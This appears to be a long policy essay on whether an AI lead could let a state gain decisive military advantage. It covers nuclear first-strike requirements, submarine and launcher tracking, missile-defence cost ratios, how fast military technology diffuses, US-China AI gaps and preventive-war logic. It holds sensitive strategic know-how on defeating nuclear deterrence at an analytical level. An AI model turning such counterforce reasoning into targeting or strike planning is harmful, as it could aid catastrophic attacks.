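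Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote him and explain the argument for such claims, which they dispute. The argument is that AI able to do most human work would speed up research and economic growth, and that a country far ahead in both would soon be far ahead in weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a more democratic world depends on democracies building such systems before authoritarian states do. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that support them. This would still involve a bargain,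 though an unequal one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. *Subnuclear dominance* would let a state subdue its opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with better drones or a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once. A *strategic monopoly* would also upset nuclear deterrence and leave rivals subject to the leader's will. It might come from sensors that made the ocean "transparent" and exposed submarines, from AI that located every mobile missile launcher, or from an effective missile shield. The paper compares the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, although the conquistadors owed much of their victory to disease and local allies.

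Only a strategic monopoly would satisfy premise 2 against a nuclear-armed state. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not dominate the world. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote about the same question with Nikita Lalwani in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on anything Russia cares about enough to threaten nuclear war.

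### Six requirements at once

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI might produce a strategic monopoly. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, lists what an attacker must do to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. The attacker must stop the rival from launching as soon as it sees the attack coming, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and underground silos, shoot down any surviving missiles it launches, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

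In his view, every requirement on the list is physically possible but has cost too much at the scale needed, and AI could bring those costs down by the mid-2030s. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt such a strike.

An attacker would have the best chance in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers on the ground and some of their submarines in port. The attacker would already know the position of every target except a few submarines at sea. But a worried government could send out its launchers and more of its submarines within days, which would make the attacker's task much harder.

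### The half-hour after launch

A missile fired from the United States takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia or China. Satellites detect the heat of the launch early, so the target may have time to fire its own missiles before the attack lands, a response strategists call *launch on warning*. Staff must alert the country's leaders, who must decide whether the attack is real and who is responsible. Their order must then reach the crews, and the missiles must leave their silos. An attacker who delays any of these steps long enough can destroy the missiles on the ground.

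Submarines near the target's coast could do much of this with existing weapons. Their missiles, fired on a low, flat path, could reach targets far inland in about ten minutes. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his analysis, Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to take in the warning and respond. He therefore considers striking before they can respond the requirement that depends least on AI.

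Nobody can be sure how leaders would respond to a warning of nuclear attack. An American official said in 1997 that the United States would confirm detonations before retaliating. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows a response to reliable information that a massive attack is on its way, and a Chinese military document also permits launch on warning. False alarms give every government a reason to wait. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser was about to wake him with news of hundreds of Soviet missiles when the adviser learned in another call that the warning was a mistake.

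AI would help the attacker most through hacking, which is entirely a matter of software. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system, but thinks AI might find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or slow it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this is the most plausible route and the hardest to assess from outside. The American nuclear command network alone includes more than 150 systems, many of which duplicate one another. An attacker would need long-term access to a rival's network, and the rival might notice and assume that a strike was coming. The attacker could test its software only on a model of that network, built from whatever its spies had learned.

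Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered them to fire. They open it if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter that can pass the authority to launch to the crew of a bunker if nobody can reach the leadership.

An attacker could kill the rival's leaders to gain time, perhaps ten minutes by Pimpale's rough guess, but he points out that this would also remove the people who could surrender. The United States faced a milder form of this problem after Khamenei's death.

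### Finding submarines

The United States has tracked a rival's missile submarines before. From the 1960s, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of American cities, and the US Navy lined the gap with underwater microphones. When longer-range missiles let these submarines stay near home, the Americans tapped Soviet undersea cables and followed the Soviet submarines with their own. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the 1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

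Submarines have since become much quieter. In 2018 a retired senior officer in US naval intelligence said the navy could not count on finding China's submarines in a crisis, though they are noisier than Russia's. Pimpale concludes that no country today can find all of another's missile submarines.

Other ways of finding a submarine each have a physical limit. Radar satellites may detect a submarine's wake on the surface, but the submarine can weaken it by going deeper or slowing down. Lasers in orbit can reach about 200 metres into the water, but they cannot pass through cloud. Neither method works through sea ice.

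Magnetic sensors detect a submarine's steel hull, but the signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive works only ten times as far away. A detector with the 6 km range that Chinese researchers reported in 2017 would cover about 113 square km, and watching all 361 million square km of ocean would take more than three million of them.

An attacker targeting only China's submarines would need far fewer detectors. The South China Sea, which borders China's main base for missile submarines, covers about 3.5 million square km, so about 31,000 would be enough. But the Chinese navy is strongest there and could find and remove them. American submarines scatter across the Atlantic and Pacific, so a Chinese attacker would need closer to three million.

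Supporters of the AI argument expect the breakthrough to come from combining weak signals from many kinds of sensor. Software could filter out the noise of the sea, match a faint sound to a faint wake, and send an underwater drone to follow the submarine. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. A century of normal progress would then take place by 2040. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States is building would face sensors fifty years more advanced than those normal progress would have produced by the end of its service life.

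The tenfold acceleration in that scenario is an assumption, though Pruet and colleagues point to real work behind it. Researchers already use AI to clean up magnetic readings. AI has also shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the most sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. AI has already made discoveries in mathematics and physics, but much of that work can be done on a computer, while a new submarine detector needs ocean trials against submarines that are trying to hide.

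Specialists disagree about whether new technology will favour the side hiding nuclear weapons or the side hunting for them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones favour the hunter. Fetter and Sankaran, in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), warn that new technologies could together allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. In 2025, Tom Stefanick compared the likely moves and countermoves and concluded that missile submarines would remain reliable for at least the next 20 years, because the side hiding them has more to gain from new technology. That side can broadcast recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jam sensors, and lead a pursuing drone past friendly ships.

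Pimpale replies that such comparisons assume both sides have the same technology. A side whose AI was years ahead could field new sensors faster than the other could redesign its submarines. He also thinks finding most of the submarines might be enough if interceptors could stop the missiles from the rest.

### Finding launchers on land

The lorries that carry some Russian and Chinese long-range missiles would pose the same problem as Iraq's Scud launchers did in 1991, except that the attacker would be watching mainly from orbit.

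How long a mobile launcher is out of sight matters more than how sharp the images are. A launcher on a lorry travelling at 60 km an hour could be anywhere within 30 km after 30 minutes out of sight, an area of about 2,800 square km. After one minute, the area is only about 3 square km, which a single warhead could cover. Pimpale puts the present gap between radar satellite passes at about half an hour and expects it to close. The United States plans to launch the first of a new set of vehicle-tracking satellites in 2028. He thinks a satellite fleet that could follow lorries across a whole country is possible now, without any advantage in AI. AI would mainly help to sort through the images.

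In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, says he thinks armed forces can now use software that draws inferences from scattered data to track and destroy aircraft carriers, submarines, missiles and groups of leaders. He describes American car insurers using similar methods. Their phone apps record speed, location and left turns, and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving.

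Pimpale acknowledges that the cheapest countermeasures take only months. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, cloth over the mesh blocks cameras, and dummy launchers multiply the targets. An attacker with better lasers might detect exhaust fumes leaking through the cloth, but the defender could then seal and ventilate the tunnels. By then the defender would have paid for a network of fixed shelters, and its launchers would have lost the freedom of movement that made them attractive, but Pimpale thinks many would still survive.

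Countries can also build more missiles. Bracken warned in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that the United States, China and Russia were all spending much more on finding mobile launchers, and that larger arsenals were one way to offset this. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, though the growth may have had other causes.

### Silos and restraint

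Silos are easy to find because they don't move, but they are hard to destroy. A concrete silo can survive anything but a very close hit, and the attacker has to hit them all before their crews fire. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy was making silos much easier to destroy. By their figures, a missile that typically lands within 50 metres of its target could wreck a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. At 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. Some shorter-range missiles had achieved 50-metre accuracy, but no missile that could cross an ocean had. Pimpale expects AI to help improve accuracy because much of the remaining work is in guidance software.

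Smaller warheads would also kill fewer people. A 1986 study simulated an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level. It estimated that the blasts would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people and the fallout 2.2 million to 14.9 million. Pimpale estimates that very accurate, very small warheads could cut the total to tens of thousands, a number he thinks governments have been willing to accept in other wars.

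His estimate is most convincing for remote silos. The 1986 study found that strikes on bomber bases, which are often near cities, would kill at least 4 million more people. A base is also much larger than a silo, so a tiny warhead is less useful there. Even if few civilians died, a state that broke the 80-year habit of not using nuclear weapons could expect isolation, and frightened neighbours might build bombs of their own.

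### The price of the last few missiles

The attacker's interceptors would have to stop any missiles that escaped, and this is where the argument that AI could cancel deterrence relies most heavily on falling costs. Pimpale's example starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, a cost-exchange ratio of ten to one against the interceptor. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, while the rival, without such AI, still paid $1 million per missile. The ratio would then be ten to one in the interceptor's favour.

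This example needs costs to fall a hundredfold, but the essay predicts only a tenfold fall, which would bring the two sides level. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and administration make up between half and two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, because the rest of the money goes on making and launching the product. He argues that AI could make parts cheaper too, because they are expensive for the same reason as rockets. A device that satellites use to find their position from the stars can cost over $100,000 but contain perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Mass production would bring some of that saving even without AI.

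Comparing one interceptor with one missile also leaves out the interceptors that are over the wrong part of the Earth. Pimpale imagines 100,000 in orbit for about $20 billion, or $200,000 each, less than a hundredth of the price the Congressional Budget Office assumed for Golden Dome. The American Physical Society's panel estimated that stopping one fast-burning missile, with 30 seconds to decide, would take 3,600 interceptors. At Pimpale's price, those would cost $720 million. The attacker's extra missile would cost about $20 million, so the defender would still spend about 36 times as much.

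A successful first strike would change that calculation. If it destroyed 99 of every 100 missiles, the rival would have to build 100 more, for $2 billion, to have one more survivor. On these figures, the shield would cost less than the missiles needed to overcome it only if the strike destroyed more than about 97% of the rival's missiles, not counting the cost of the strike itself.

The present American system would struggle even with that. It has 44 land-based interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If crews fired four at each warhead, and each shot succeeded or failed independently, they could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

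### Certainty without a rehearsal

He and Lalwani are most persuasive on how confident an attacker could be of success. Suppose a rival has six submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will find all six about 74% of the time. At 99% each, the figure rises to 94%, which still leaves a 6% risk of missing at least one submarine and losing many cities. The chances might not be independent, since a trick that hid one submarine could hide them all.

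The attacker also could not practise the whole operation. It could follow individual submarines in peacetime, but it could not sink them to test the system. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to bet the country on that claim and on China not having fooled the system. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could help a weaker side deceive sensors as much as it helps the stronger side read them. Hendrycks and his co-authors list AI-generated deception among possible superweapons, but it may be more useful to a state hiding its weapons than to one searching for them.

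Some strategists reply that certainty is the wrong standard. American policy has long included *damage limitation*, attacking an enemy's nuclear forces so that fewer can strike back. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In the model of nuclear crises that Kroenig uses, a leader who would suffer 50 units of harm in a war over a prize worth 1 should hold out only while the risk of war is below 2%. If AI cut that harm to 5 units, the leader could hold out until the risk was nearly 17%. A partial advantage might therefore win concessions even if a first strike remained unsafe.

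But a rival that cared ten times as much about the dispute would cancel that gain, so a partial advantage would matter most in disputes that the rival could accept losing. The harm would also probably not fall in proportion to the number of missiles destroyed. A tenth of China's present arsenal is about 60 warheads, which could be aimed at most large American cities.

### Seven months against several years

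A state that led in AI would still have to build whatever it needed to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Pimpale estimates how long that would take, even with AI doing much of the design work.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| American lead over China in AI in 2026 | about 7 months |
| Satellites and sensors to find submarines | 2 to 4 years |
| Defence against a weakened retaliation | 3 to 5 years |
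| New submarines for the defender | 5 to 7 years |

If the leader were seven months ahead, its rival would have equally good AI long before the leader finished its satellites. The rival could use that AI to improve its decoys, repair its software and design its own sensors. Mass production would slow the leader down further. Pimpale regards it as the largest technical uncertainty, because much of the knowledge it requires is in workers' habits, and no one has written it down for an AI to learn.

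Building on this scale is also hard to hide. When the United States deployed a missile defence battery in South Korea against North Korea, China protested that the system might help the United States tell real Chinese warheads from decoys. China would surely react more strongly to 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and might try to sabotage the leading state's AI projects before they were ready.

Some of these points also favour the leader. Its lead could grow if AI began to speed up AI research, or if laboratories stopped leaking their methods. Satellites and underwater drones take less time to build than submarines (last row of the table), which is a problem for the defender. Winter-Levy adds that a breakthrough in analysing data that a state already collects would need no new hardware, so rivals might not know it had happened. He and Lalwani therefore take seriously the possibility that very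 fast progress could leave the target vulnerable until it adapted.

Even then, military staffs would have to test the system, rewrite their plans and persuade a political leader to use it. Bracken expects AI to make hidden forces much easier to find, but he also writes that "no advantage lasts very long", since rivals either imitate it or improve on it. A strategic monopoly is conceivable, but it would require an AI lead several times longer than today's and years of construction that the rival failed to notice or counter.

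### Using the advantage

If all six requirements were met, the leader might never need to launch a strike. Pimpale describes a public version of the strategy, in which the leader shows its rival that nuclear retaliation would fail, and the rival gives in without a fight. He says the leader would have "enormous leverage". But a rival coerced this way would have as much reason as the Finns in 1939 to expect another demand. It might use its weapons while it still could.

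An actual strike would be brute force, and it could achieve much if the leading state wanted only to disarm its enemy. But more than a billion people in China, or some 140 million in Russia, would still live under a government with an army and probably a few hidden warheads. The leading state would need that government, or another one, to hand over the warheads.

### A government or a company

In the 1940s the United States government owned the nuclear factories, patents and bombs, whereas private companies are building the most capable AI. Pruet and colleagues note that American private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion. By then the largest cloud computing companies were spending several times $100 billion on AI infrastructure. Definitions of decisive strategic advantage usually allow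 a company to hold one.

A company would have trouble using such an advantage alone, because it has no warheads, missile submarines or early-warning radars. But a government that relied on the company's AI to find a rival's submarines would need the company to keep the system running and unaltered. Ukraine has had this kind of dependence on SpaceX, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that the United States can face a similar problem with its own companies.

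Anthropic wanted the government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood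 in mid-November.

The Pentagon reasonably worries that a supplier could change or withhold its software in a war. Anthropic's worry is also reasonable, since a company that sells a general-purpose system without conditions has no say in how the buyer uses it. The government could punish Anthropic because competitors also sell to the armed forces. If one company were as far ahead of the others as Pimpale's scenario requires one country to be, the government would have to accept its terms, take it over or do without the technology.

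## How long does a lead in military technology last?

The Pentagon could risk its quarrel with Anthropic because other companies sell similar models. A state that leads the world in some weapon likewise loses its position when its rivals acquire something similar. Whether the lead lasts, as Premise 4 claims, therefore depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a military technology from its first owner to others.

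### From first use to a rival's arsenal

The United States was first with each of the weapons below. The dates for guided bombs and drones are approximate.

| Weapon | First American use | First rival to have it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Test in November 1952 (no state has used one in war) | Soviet Union, test in November 1955 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Soviet Union, test in August 1949 | 4 years |
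| Laser-guided bomb | Vietnam, 1968 | Soviet Union, mid-1970s | about 7 years |
| Missile-armed drone | Afghanistan, 2001 | China, early 2010s | about 10 years |
| Stealth aircraft | Panama, 1989 | China, fighter in service in 2017 | about 27 years |

The two nuclear leads were the shortest, even though governments guarded nuclear secrets more closely than any others. Soviet spies in the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union catch up, but Stalin also wanted the bomb badly enough to commit much of a ruined economy to building it. No rival was in such a hurry to copy stealth, and that lead lasted longer.

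A rival can also weaken a lead by finding a way to counter the technology. In March 1999 a Serb crew shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with a missile system that the Soviet Union had designed around 1960. It was the only F-117 the Americans lost in combat, so stealth remained valuable, but they could no longer count on flying the aircraft without losses.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) gives the best-known explanation of why some weapons spread faster than others. Horowitz argues that the speed depends on how much a weapon costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it well. The atomic bomb was very expensive, but an air force that already had bombers could adopt it fairly easily, so a rich and determined state could follow the leader. Aircraft carriers required both money and a new kind of navy, and few states have ever run them well. Innovations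 that are cheap but disrupt established practices help newcomers most. His example is suicide bombing, which newer armed groups adopted and older ones such as ETA, the Basque separatists, did not.

The Soviet Union had laser-guided bombs in the 1970s, but Russian aircraft over Syria in 2015 still dropped mostly unguided ones. Owning a weapon is therefore a poor measure of whether a state has caught up. An air force also needs enough bombs, sensors to aim them, and crews who have practised.

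Weapons spread faster when their parts are sold on the civilian market, as small drone parts are, and when friendly states share what they learn in war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a learning community that is already operating.

### The case that the field is levelling

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. He wrote that Iran hit at least eight American aircraft even under heavy American bombing.

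Small drones grew out of a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, so the United States cannot stop anyone from getting them. It has also struggled to make its own. By Scharre's figures, Ukraine was producing four million drones a year while the US Army was buying 50,000, and the Pentagon planned to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027. Scharre thinks China nearly matches the United States in AI because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called *distillation*.

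He also cites a study of land wars from 1956 to 1992 by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. Scharre argues that because most armies fight with similar equipment, the advantage goes to whoever uses it better. Britain had the first aircraft carriers but gave naval aviation to the Royal Air Force, and fell behind Japan and the United States. But Biddle's average covers only wars that happened, and a state too far behind to win may give way without fighting.

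Scharre's argument supports the view that leads will be short better than it supports his statement that the United States has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies. He wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, which makes sense only if America has a lead in chips to protect. He also thinks good policy could stretch a three-month lead in AI to 18 months.

### Ukraine

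When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its air force was much larger and newer than Ukraine's. Its first strikes hit many fixed radars and bases, but Ukraine had moved many of its mobile missile batteries shortly beforehand. Once those batteries were working again, Russian pilots had to fly low, where soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles could hit them. Within weeks they had mostly stopped flying deep into Ukrainian-held territory. They now release glide bombs, which have wings and satellite guidance, from well behind their own lines. Russia had the aircraft for a campaign against air defences but little practice in running one, which is the kind of organisational gap Horowitz meant.

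With neither air force in control of the sky, cheap drones took over much of the work of aircraft and artillery. The most common is the FPV (first-person view) drone, which a pilot steers into its target using video from its camera. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million of them this year (Charter 97 (2026), *Украина резко нарастила производство FPV-дронов*). In July President Zelensky said that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Either figure is at least double the one Scharre had used a month earlier. In October the defence ministry said that deliveries were running at almost 3.7 times the 2025 rate (Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

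Ukraine has set aside about €30 billion for 9 million drones this year, or roughly €3,300 each, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. The simplest cost much less. In July, Chiu (2026) reported that one had destroyed a Russian helicopter, in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*. Many FPV drones miss, but even if 1,000 had failed before one hit, Ukraine would have spent about $400,000 to destroy a helicopter worth 47 times as much. Zelensky said in September that captured documents showed Russia also planned to spend $12 billion next year on jet-powered drones and similar weapons, as Fratsyvir (2026) reported in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*.

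These drones have made it very hard to move near the front. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who invests in drone makers, wrote in Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* that about 3,000 Ukrainians fly reconnaissance drones around the clock along a 750-mile front. Any troops who gather for an attack are spotted and then fired on within minutes. Firsov says Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 men to two to four.

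Drones are only part of the explanation. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, wrote in Foreign Affairs that neither army has managed large-scale manoeuvre since mid-2023, and he stressed that both had lost armour and elite units early in the war. Minefields also slow every advance.

Cheap weapons don't always favour the attacker, either. Scharre points out that a $4 million Patriot missile costs far more than an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, which costs between $7,000 and $35,000. But Ukrainian interceptor drones cost under $2,000, according to Powers, so a defender could use three against even the cheapest Shahed and still spend less than the attacker.

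Some of Ukraine's drones also still depend on SpaceX. In November, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, disrupted the crews who hunt Shaheds. Kryzhanivska relays a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed.

### Quantity against quality

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), makes a more general argument for cheap weapons. It advises the American military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report describes a hypothetical battle in which 950 simple drones defeat 300 excellent robotic jets, even though each jet destroys enemies nine times as fast as a drone does.

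The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. If every unit can shoot at every enemy unit, a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The 300 jets, each with nine times the quality of a drone, have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The 950 drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500. When the last jet is destroyed, the number of drones left is the square root of the difference, about 300.

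Low cost matters for the same reason. The RAND team estimate that a state could buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one of China's crewed J-20s, so each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good (4.7²) to make up for the difference in numbers. The team think the largest advantage anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent is probably about nine to one, a figure that comes from Germany's Me 262 jet and the American P-51 in 1945. Robots also need no pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

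This result depends on all the drones being able to fight at once. If the jets could meet them one at a time, each side's strength would be its numbers multiplied by its quality, which gives the jets 2,700 and the drones 950. The jets would win with about 194 aircraft left. Long-range missiles, jamming, or an attack on the drones' bases could bring a battle closer to this case. The nine-to-one limit on the quality advantage also applies only to fights between peers, and the gap between the American and Iraqi air forces in 1991 was much wider.

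Like Geist, the RAND team think that AI could help the weaker side to hide, and they suggest software that coordinates decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. They also note that nobody knows a reliably fast method for combining data from many sensors. But this limit applies to the worst cases, and approximate answers may often be good enough to aim a weapon.

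If the RAND team are right, a lead in the most sophisticated AI may matter less than a lead in manufacturing. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the related point that relatively simple models can guide cheap weapons against far more expensive ones. China's drone industry gives it an obvious advantage here. But Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, also from RAND, think that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces (*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, 2026).

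### When AI speeds up research

People who expect a lasting lead can argue that these precedents don't apply to AI, because AI helps to design its successors, as bombs and aircraft did not. A country with better AI can improve its AI faster, so on this view the lead grows each month, and a rival's copy is out of date by the time it is ready.

Whether faster research lengthens a lead depends on why research speeds up. Suppose each country's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, and the rival reaches every stage seven months after the leader. The gap then stays at seven months. But if AI makes research ten times faster, the leader makes 70 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly six years' worth, in those seven months. The leader would have an enormous advantage for a short time.

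Now suppose the leader stays twice as fast because it has something the rival cannot get. After three years, its lead will have grown from seven months of ordinary progress to 43, and it will keep growing. Premise 4 depends on something like this second case.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon. Economists call such inventions *general-purpose technologies*. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, use electricity as their main case and argue that these technologies affect militaries broadly but slowly, largely through gains in the wider economy. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their plants around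 many small motors.

Ding and Dafoe's theory weakens the case for sudden dominance, because a slow payoff gives rivals time to get the same technology. It also supports the case for a slower kind of lead, because they expect the largest military gains to go to countries with a strong industrial base in the new technology, which is much harder to copy than a single weapon. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that cheaper Chinese models may be undermining the American strategy of having the best ones. AI may also spread through an economy faster than electricity did, because it can do part of the reorganising itself, but people still have to build the factories and train the troops.

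### The gap between American and Chinese models

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone can download and run them. Most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks how far Chinese models trail American ones and compares open-weight models with closed ones. In April, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI (2026), estimated the gap in hacking ability. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

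| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed or American models |
|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| Open-weight models at hacking, July 2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |

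These figures measure different things, but none suggests that the American lead is growing. Raschka's method probably understates the lag slightly, because he counts from the first closed model that equalled or beat the Chinese score, and if that model beat it, its developer may have reached the same level earlier. He also notes that companies may have stronger unreleased models. If a laboratory used such a model to speed up its own research, the public figures would not show the lead growing until later.

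A general score can also hide a large gap in a particular skill. On 18 July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier model had "all but erased" the American lead. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which copies another model's answers, may explain the difference. If so, distillation passes on a model's general ability better than its hardest skills, and a leader could keep an edge in the skills that matter most in war.

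### What a growing lead would need

For the American lead to grow, AI would have to speed up American research more than Chinese research, and keep doing so for years. Companies would have to keep their best models private and stop rivals from distilling or stealing them. The United States would also have to turn the extra research into working weapons for its armed forces before China caught up. A lead of three to eight months is far shorter than the years that Pimpale thinks it would take to prepare a disarming strike. Finally, the new weapons would have to be hard to counter cheaply.

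Computing power is the most likely source of a lasting difference in speed. If two countries have identical models but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run ten times as many copies to design sensors or sort satellite images. Chips are also much harder to copy than software. Scharre therefore wants to keep them from China, but US policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved the sale of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China, although none had arrived by April.

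## Does the prospect of one-sided dominance make war more likely?

A rival can act before it knows whether a lead will last. If China's leaders came to believe that American chips were about to give the United States an advantage they could never counter, their best chance to act would come before that advantage was complete. American leaders who feared a Chinese lead would be in the same position.

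### Fighting while there is still a chance

Preventive war arises from a *commitment problem*. Two states may fail to reach a deal that both prefer to fighting because one of them will later be strong enough to break it.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 10, of which 1 becomes available this year and 9 in later years. B would have a 40% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 5% chance next year, when A's new weapons are ready. Each side would lose 1 by fighting, whoever wins, and the winner would keep everything from then on. If they fight now, B can expect 3 (40% of 10, less 1) and A can expect 5. Both would prefer any split that gave B more than 3 and A more than 5 to war. But A can hand over only 1 this year. Next year B would expect to lose by fighting, since 5% of 9, less 1, is below zero, so A will have no reason to give it anything. B can count on at most 1 by waiting,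 which is less than the 3 it expects from war now, so it attacks.

Nobody in this example has misjudged anything, and A may intend to be generous. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining can fail this way even when each side knows everything about the other.

Whether B fights depends partly on how fast its chance is falling. If it fell only to 35%, B's threat would still be worth 2.15 next year. With this year's 1, that makes 3.15, slightly more than B could expect from war. B fights only if it expects its chance to drop below a third. If fighting cost B more than 3, it would wait however fast it was declining.

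Germany in 1914 is the usual example. The foreign minister later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. It also studied strikes on China's nuclear sites before the first Chinese test in 1964 but did not carry them out. Governments have mostly taken preventive action against countries that could not do them much harm in return.

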